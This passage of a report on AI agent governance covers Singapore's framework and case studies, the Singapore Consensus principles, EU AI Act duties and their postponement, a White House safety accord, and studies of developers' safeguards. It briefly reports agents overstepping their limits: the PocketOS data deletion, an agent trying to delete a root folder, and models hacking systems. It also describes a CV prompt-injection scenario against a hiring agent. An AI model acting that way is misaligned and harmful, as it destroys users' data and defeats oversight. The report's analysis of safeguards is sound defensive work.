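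One of the framework's case studies shows what structural controls can and can't prevent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details. The agent receives only reference codes, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal a salary. The hardware also blocks any action outside the director's limits, but the agent could still approve a false expense claim that fits within them.

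For a fuller list of controls, IMDA refers readers to a GovTech framework described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee. Organisations using the framework identify where in the system each risk comes from, how the system could fail and what harm would follow. For instance, an agent that manages data might crash a database by sending it too many repeated queries. Each risk has its own controls, sorted into those that every organisation must adopt, those that organisations can adapt, and extra ones for high-risk systems. This ranking helps a small team decide what to do first. Khoo and colleagues warn that significant risk is likely to remain even after an organisation adds several controls.

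### Approvals and whether they still work

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others the user chooses. A delivery route twice as long as the median would count as unusual. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the company can require the approver to write a justification. If no approver is available, the action should not run.

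Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language before it asks for approval. It can also ask again about a command the user has already approved. For example, if a developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval when a similar command also writes an unexpected file. This could prevent some of the harm from overly broad permission rules, which OpenAI and Anthropic both found to be common.

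IMDA suggests checking whether human oversight is still working by tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Few rejections or very fast decisions may be signs of rubber-stamping. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's, but such a reviewer may be the only one reading the requests if most of the staff approve everything.

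The rejection rate alone can't show whether a reviewer rejects the right actions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 has the same 2% rejection rate as a careless one who rejects 20 at random, but the careless reviewer would catch only 0.4 of the dangerous requests on average. Response times might distinguish them if the careless reviewer is also faster. Planted requests, like those in Anthropic's study, would measure the difference directly.

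### A case study: Dayos's IT help desk

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that automates office work, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before the launch, Dayos asked three questions about each type of ticket: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the answers to decide how much the agent could do.

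| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a solution and acts when the employee who asked confirms it |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the list of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

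Dayos sets the level of human involvement separately for each kind of task. If two of a company's systems stop exchanging data, the agent checks the logs, queries both systems, identifies the likely cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix. An engineer reads the summary and decides whether to run the fix. If an employee asks for a password reset, the agent can handle it without an engineer.

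Dayos considers the routine tickets fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives someone access to salary records by mistake, Dayos can withdraw the access, but the person may already have read them. The employee who requests the access also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation doesn't protect against misuse.

The agent also sorts the tickets, and an access request can look much like a change to permissions. If the agent misclassifies a ticket, the engineer's review may be skipped. Dayos could guard against this by giving the agent credentials that can't change sensitive permissions, however it classifies the ticket.

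A reviewer audits a sample of the routine tickets biweekly, using the agent's record of how it classified each one and how confident it was. The audit's value depends on the sample size, which Dayos doesn't report. If six of 600 routine tickets were wrong and the reviewer checked 5% of the 600, the chance of finding at least one of the six would be only about 27%. The agent's stated reasons may also mislead the reviewer, a risk that IMDA notes for written reasoning in general.

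Dayos reports how much money it saved but not how many tickets the agent got wrong. Cyber Sierra, which built an agent to fill in security questionnaires, reports that it cut more than 100 hours of work to 15 minutes but gives no error rate. These case studies show that companies can follow the framework's advice, but they are weak evidence that the advice reduces harm, particularly because the companies supplied them.

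### The ten principles of the Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report on managing agents lists ten principles, each meant to address a particular hazard.

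| Stage | Principle | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent gains or uses more access than its task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority |
| | Auditability | Investigators have no record of what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | A company releases an agent without knowing how it might fail |
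| | Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit the agent, its tools or its suppliers |
| | Multi-agent stability | Faults spread and grow as agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | The agent drifts away from the behaviour its developers approved |
| | Interruptibility | Nobody can stop, pause or reverse a harmful action |
| | Legibility | People can't understand how the agent reached its decisions |
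| | Human oversight | The agent takes high-stakes actions without meaningful human review |

Some of these principles overlap with OpenAI's seven practices from 2023, but adversarial resilience covers the hijacking of agents, which OpenAI left out. Auditability means that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did, while legibility means that users can understand it. A complete list of 400 commands would let an investigator reconstruct a session, but most users would learn little from it.

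The stages only show where each principle matters most. Least privilege, for instance, also matters while the agent is running, because its permissions should change with its task.

### Who does what

The companion report divides the work on each principle among the companies involved. The table shows the division for least privilege, auditability and adversarial resilience.

| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer | Cloud platform |
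|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits permissions to the current task and checks access before each tool call | Adapts the limits to its own setting and decides which actions need fresh authorisation | Provides isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks |
| Auditability | Builds logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and lets users inspect them | Protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts | No separate duty |
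| Adversarial resilience | Red-teams the agent continuously, including its use of tools | Tests its own connections to tools and suppliers, for example by simulating a compromised tool | Offers testing services such as automated scans for weaknesses |

Under adversarial resilience, model developers also have a duty to attack the model before they release it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records consistent.

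In the PocketOS deletion, Cursor was the agent developer, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the cloud platform. The division of duties is fairly clear for the first two. Cursor should have checked the agent's access before each tool call, and PocketOS should have kept a powerful token away from the agent. The platform's duty to provide isolated environments fits Railway less well, because Railway's part was to issue the token and carry out the deletion.

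The principle of traceable identity fits Railway better. Under it, cloud platforms should tie each credential to the environment meant to use it, so that a stolen or misplaced credential won't work elsewhere. If Railway had tied PocketOS's token to the program that managed its web domains, Cursor's agent could not have used it. A company that reads only the guidance on least privilege could miss this safeguard.

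The contributors call their findings "exploratory" and say there is less agreement about agents than about better-established AI risks. They looked for practices that several developers or governments had independently adopted or recommended, but widespread agreement doesn't show that a practice works. Approval prompts, for example, had plenty of support before Anthropic's study cast doubt on them.

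The sources aren't fully independent either. IMDA helped organise and write the companion report, which cites IMDA's framework under six of its ten principles. The report also excludes the risk of an agent that works exactly as its developers built it but pursues harmful goals. Its principles cover agents that malfunction, or that people misuse or compromise.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

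The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, regardless of how much autonomy it has. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The high-risk category also includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

X0PA, another company in Singapore's case studies, sells agents that score and rank job candidates. EU law would classify those agents as high-risk, but not a coding agent that works on ordinary business software. The high-risk duties therefore wouldn't cover deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS, despite the damage they caused.

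Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. But a deployer can become the provider by changing what a system is for. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties, including testing and documentation that it is poorly equipped to handle.

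### What the high-risk duties require

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider first has to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and then add safeguards against those that remain. This resembles the system safety advice to remove a hazard before adding another layer of protection. The provider also has to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

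Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't explicitly require them to include an agent's tool calls or approvals, or to be protected against tampering by a hash chain or similar method. Two providers could therefore both claim to comply even if one's logs were much more useful to an investigator than the other's.

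Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output and stop it. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, but a permission classifier alone would probably not be enough, because the duty concerns oversight by people. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

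Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system has to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses and change its behaviour, which would include prompt injection. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider has to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later behaviour. The article doesn't mention red-teaming, but separate rules in the Act require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. The European Commission enforces those rules, which could figure in its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

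Suppose a job applicant hides text in a CV that instructs a hiring agent to rank that applicant first. Article 15 requires the provider to have built defences against such attacks. If those defences fail, the recruiter must be able to override the ranking under Article 14, and the logs required by Article 12 should help the provider find out what happened. Article 9 then requires the provider to account for the attack in its risk management, which could lead to a new test or a tighter limit. The Act therefore treats limits, records and tests as parts of one process, much as Shavit and colleagues did.

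The Act also regulates some testing. A provider that wants to try a hiring agent on real applicants before release needs a registered test plan and, in most cases, the applicants' consent. It must also be able to disregard or reverse the agent's decisions.

### The postponement

The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

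The delay gives companies and standards bodies more time to work out, for example, what counts as an adequate log for an agent. It also leaves people who apply for jobs in 2027 without these protections for most of the year, even if an agent ranks their applications. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) and applies to agents only through those models.

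*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

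Under the accord, the companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it avoids the argument over whether internal research is exempt. That argument complicates the Commission's case against OpenAI.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text leaves open whether the measures could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October, the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according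 to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

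Stan points out that the auditors have no set finish date. The companies could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside has assessed a single control. The auditors will also start up to a month before the minimum standards are due. They could use that time to help improve the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging a company against it.

The deadlines are for internal standards, so each company may be able to choose how strict its own are. One company might require monitoring for every test in which a model uses tools, while another might require it only for tests it considers dangerous. Both could pass their audits despite having very different levels of protection. However, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would make the audits easier to compare.

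The companies will also choose their auditors and presumably pay them, so the auditors would lack financial independence. But a paid auditor with wide access and a duty to report to the board might still learn more than the unpaid reviewers from METR and Redwood Research could in six days at OpenAI.

### Comparing the four

| | Who should act | Evidence | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
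| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Risk assessments, test results, logs and checks on human approvers | No penalty under the framework |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | Developers, deployers, cloud platforms and outside evaluators | Evaluations, red-team results and tamper-evident logs | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Risk management records, technical documentation, tests against preset thresholds and automatic logs | Once the duties apply, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for large companies |
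| White House accord | The six signatories | An outside auditor's assessment and reports to a board committee | No legal penalty under the accord |

The accord is the most relevant of the four to OpenAI's July incident. Under it, an auditor would have to assess whether the company's controls were working, which the METR review did not cover. The EU's high-risk duties would not have applied to an internal hacking test, even if they had not been postponed. Singapore's framework advises companies to balance realistic testing against the danger of giving an agent tools that affect the real world, but OpenAI did not have to follow it.

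None of the four would have required PocketOS, Cursor or Railway to do anything differently. Singapore's framework has the most practical advice for a company in PocketOS's position. IMDA suggests asking suppliers for narrowly scoped API keys and logs of tool calls, and settling security arrangements and performance guarantees in the contract. If a supplier can't provide these, the company should consider another supplier or give the agent less to do.

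A contract can make voluntary measures enforceable. If Railway had promised in writing that tokens for web domains could not delete data, PocketOS could have held it to that promise. Large customers can often negotiate such terms, but a small company usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract. It may then need to rely on checking what its tokens can do and keeping its own backups.

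## What other developers do: interviews, code surveys and published disclosures

Interviews, surveys of open-source code and a review of published documents give some idea of which safeguards ordinary developers build themselves. Most developers limit their agents in some way. Fewer keep logs that an investigator could use, and adversarial testing is rare.

### Developers at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had built agents for users and tried to reduce the risks. Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product. In an interview of about an hour, they ranked five of those risks, then picked one risk that their team had tried to reduce and listed its causes, consequences and the controls they had applied.

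The developers interviewed were mostly concerned with whether the product would work. Nineteen talked about the model getting things wrong, 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of personal or confidential information. Ten worried about attacks on, or damage to, the systems an agent connects to. IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all the computer's other files. Eight worried that an agent would break its written rules. The developers said little about wider effects such as job losses.

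| Measure | Developers who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows or restricted outputs | 15 | The agent follows predefined steps and no longer chooses its own |
| Checks on the agent's work | 14 | A second agent checks that the explanation matches the recommended steps |
| Traces, notices or sources for users | 13 | Users can see what information the agent relied on |
| Filtering of data | 11 | Dummy data replaces personal details |
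| Control of access to data and tools | 9 | An agent with confidential sales data can't pass it to Google Search |
| Fewer or narrower tools | 8 | Each tool has one specific purpose |
| Human approval | 7 | The agent asks before it runs a deletion |
| Time limits | 3 | The agent stops waiting for a slow tool |

These counts understate how common each measure is. Each developer described the controls for only one risk, so the other 28 products may well have had human approval somewhere. Interviews also depend on what people remember, and these developers may have been less frank because the interviewer also worked at IBM. However, developers elsewhere may do less, because Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience of reducing risks, at a company with its own AI ethics board.

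### Safeguards in open-source code

Reading a project's code avoids relying on its developers' memories. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Wei found them through keyword searches, related research and leads from projects already on the list, and excluded prompt collections and simple wrappers around a model. AI agents helped read the code, and people re-examined 15 of the projects, with 94% initial agreement.

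Wei found that 17% of the projects ran an agent's commands directly on the computer with no isolation. Another 45% ran them in a separate process, which is a weak barrier because the process can usually still read the user's files. Another 31% used containers, which give a program its own restricted files and network access. The remaining 7% used WebAssembly, a kind of sandbox that grants a program only specific abilities.

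Audit logs were less developed. Wei found none in 40% of the projects and only basic text logs in 35%. A further 20% kept structured records with details such as times and user identities. Only 5%, or three or four projects, had tamper-evident logs of the kind the Singapore Consensus recommends.

The sample provides little evidence about commercial software, because volunteers or other outside communities led 64 of the 70 projects and a code survey can't include systems that companies keep private. At least 16 of the projects were variants or relatives of OpenClaw, so they may have copied some design choices from each other.

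*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 152 of these projects, an agent had several ways to do similar things. For example, it might be able to delete a file through a file tool, a shell command or a plugin. Of those 152 projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation control, 70% had sandboxing and 66% had permission rules.

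However, the controls did not always cover every way an agent could take an action. An approval prompt on the file tool does not protect a file if the agent can delete it with a shell command that needs no approval. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control was present in the project, not whether users left it on or it worked.

### How developers test their agents

Dai and colleagues found that most testing checked basic functions. Tests rarely covered attacks, attempts to cross a boundary, or failures that develop over several tool calls.

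Even the ordinary tests have large gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. It focused on the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, such as the code that turns a tool call into an action. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in it, and the tests caught 34% of them. Kimi Code's tests caught the most, at 71%, while RD-Agent's caught less than 4%.

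The tests generally covered checks on tool actions better than the code that coordinates an agent's steps. A tool that Xiong and colleagues built to write better tests found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Many may have nothing to do with safety, but a bug in the harness can disable a limit, as Cursor's Plan Mode bug did.

The best evidence on commercial agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring or comparing versions in live use. In the survey, 74% used people to judge the agent's output, though only 31 respondents answered that question.

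The teams had practical reasons for this. In regulated industries there was little public data to test on, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Mistakes could also take a long time to appear. A team whose agent prepared insurance approvals might learn of an error only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

### Limits as a substitute for tests

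Teams that couldn't test thoroughly often restricted the agent instead. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Teams may allow longer runs now that models are more capable. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 also used structured workflows, in which developers decide the main steps in advance. One agent investigated faults in live software but could only write reports for engineers, who made any changes themselves.

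Shavit and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, and it is a sensible choice if the limit is strong. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, even if it has barely been tested.

Human review is a riskier substitute because it often serves as both the limit on the agent and the test of its reliability. If a company measures reliability by how often reviewers accept the agent's proposals, and the reviewers begin approving by habit, more harmful actions get through while the measured reliability goes up. The reviewers in these companies were often experts in the task, so they may be more careful than the hired testers in Anthropic's study, but a company can't tell whether they are without planting errors or running a separate test.

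Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That team kept the agent in a sandbox and ran rigorous automated checks before any change reached the live system.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, covers 30 prominent agents and is based on information that was public on 31 December 2025. Each agent had to be a general-purpose product that people could use without engineering skills, and had to either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. The index has 45 entries for each agent, eight of them about safety.

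Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine agents had documented sandboxing, ten gave detailed records of their actions, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

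Companies published little safety information even about the most autonomous agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information for only one.

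A company may do more than it publishes. HubSpot, for instance, had a security firm attack its Breeze agents but released neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues therefore distinguish "None found" from "None". They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Unpublished tests do little to help customers compare products.

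### Whether the parts come together

Developers who limit autonomy often do not keep good logs or run adversarial tests. The table compares the evidence. Each column counts something different, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| | IBM interviews (35 developers) | Open-source code | Public information (30 products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 7 described it | 93% of 152 projects had approval or authorisation controls | At least 7 required it for certain actions |
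| Isolation | No separate count | 83% of 70 projects, including 38% with containers or WebAssembly | 9 documented it |
| Records | 13 gave users traces, notices or sources | 60% of 70 projects, including 25% with structured or tamper-evident logs | 10 gave detailed action traces |
| Safety testing | No separate count | Tests of attacks and boundaries were rare | 3 documented outside testing |

None of these studies reports how many projects combine all three parts. By Wei's figures, 83% of projects isolate commands and 40% have no audit log, so at least 23% (83 + 40 − 100), or about 16 of the 70 projects, isolate commands but have no audit log. Similarly, if 93% of projects have approval controls and adversarial tests are rare, most projects with approval controls must lack adversarial tests.

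Some features did tend to appear together. Wei reports that every project with containers also had a policy engine (software that checks actions against a set of rules), compared with 23% of the other projects. This link needs some caution, because Wei also puts the share of projects with both at 89%, which is impossible if only 31% use containers. Projects with stronger isolation also tended to have clearer audit trails, though Wei gives no figure for this.

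Projects in which one agent delegated work to several others usually saved more of their history. Wei found file storage in 85% of these projects, compared with 20% of single-agent projects. This history helps the agents continue their work, but it isn't necessarily an audit log. More capable projects did not reliably have better safeguards. Some projects gave agents broad powers with little oversight, while others gave them narrow abilities but invested in safety early.

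### Why developers do more or less

The most common obstacle at IBM was the engineering work that safeguards need, including maintenance as risks change. Of the 35 developers, 22 mentioned it. Twelve said safeguards could make the agent perform worse, and one of them said "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Ten said safeguards competed with other business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure.

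Developers gave a risk higher priority when it threatened the product's success. Fourteen considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 the severity of failures in live use, 11 legal compliance, and nine the concerns of clients or the business. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, while only 3% put governance first.

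These priorities may explain why limits are more common than adversarial tests. A fixed workflow makes an agent more predictable, which customers notice even if no one attacks it. Logs also have everyday uses. One IBM developer needed traces because the team couldn't fix an output it couldn't reproduce, and another had clients in regulated industries who wanted a record of "each and every step". An adversarial test takes time and may delay a release, but customers see no benefit unless the company publishes the result or an attack later fails.

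Some developers also doubted that the available safeguards worked. Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. Thirteen said mature controls did not yet exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. A developer working on legal compliance said there was "almost no way" to tell whether an answer was correct.

Reliance on suppliers can make a risk seem less urgent. Fourteen IBM developers ranked risks partly by how much they trusted the model, tools and other components. One worried less about faulty tool calls because agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". Most products in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies test their models extensively, but they can't test every combination of tools and permissions that customers add. PocketOS's setup, for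 example, included an overly powerful token.

Companies and teams can also leave risks for one another to handle. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally offer optional safeguards and leave customers to set them up. Fifteen developers at IBM said that some risks belonged to other teams or fell outside their job. One team had to work around a vulnerability in another team's tool because the other team did not consider it a priority.

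Regulation can set a deadline for such work and make someone responsible for it. The developers who ranked risks by legal compliance mentioned the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. Lee and colleagues interviewed them before the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The delay has since eased the immediate pressure on some developers to add logs and tests.
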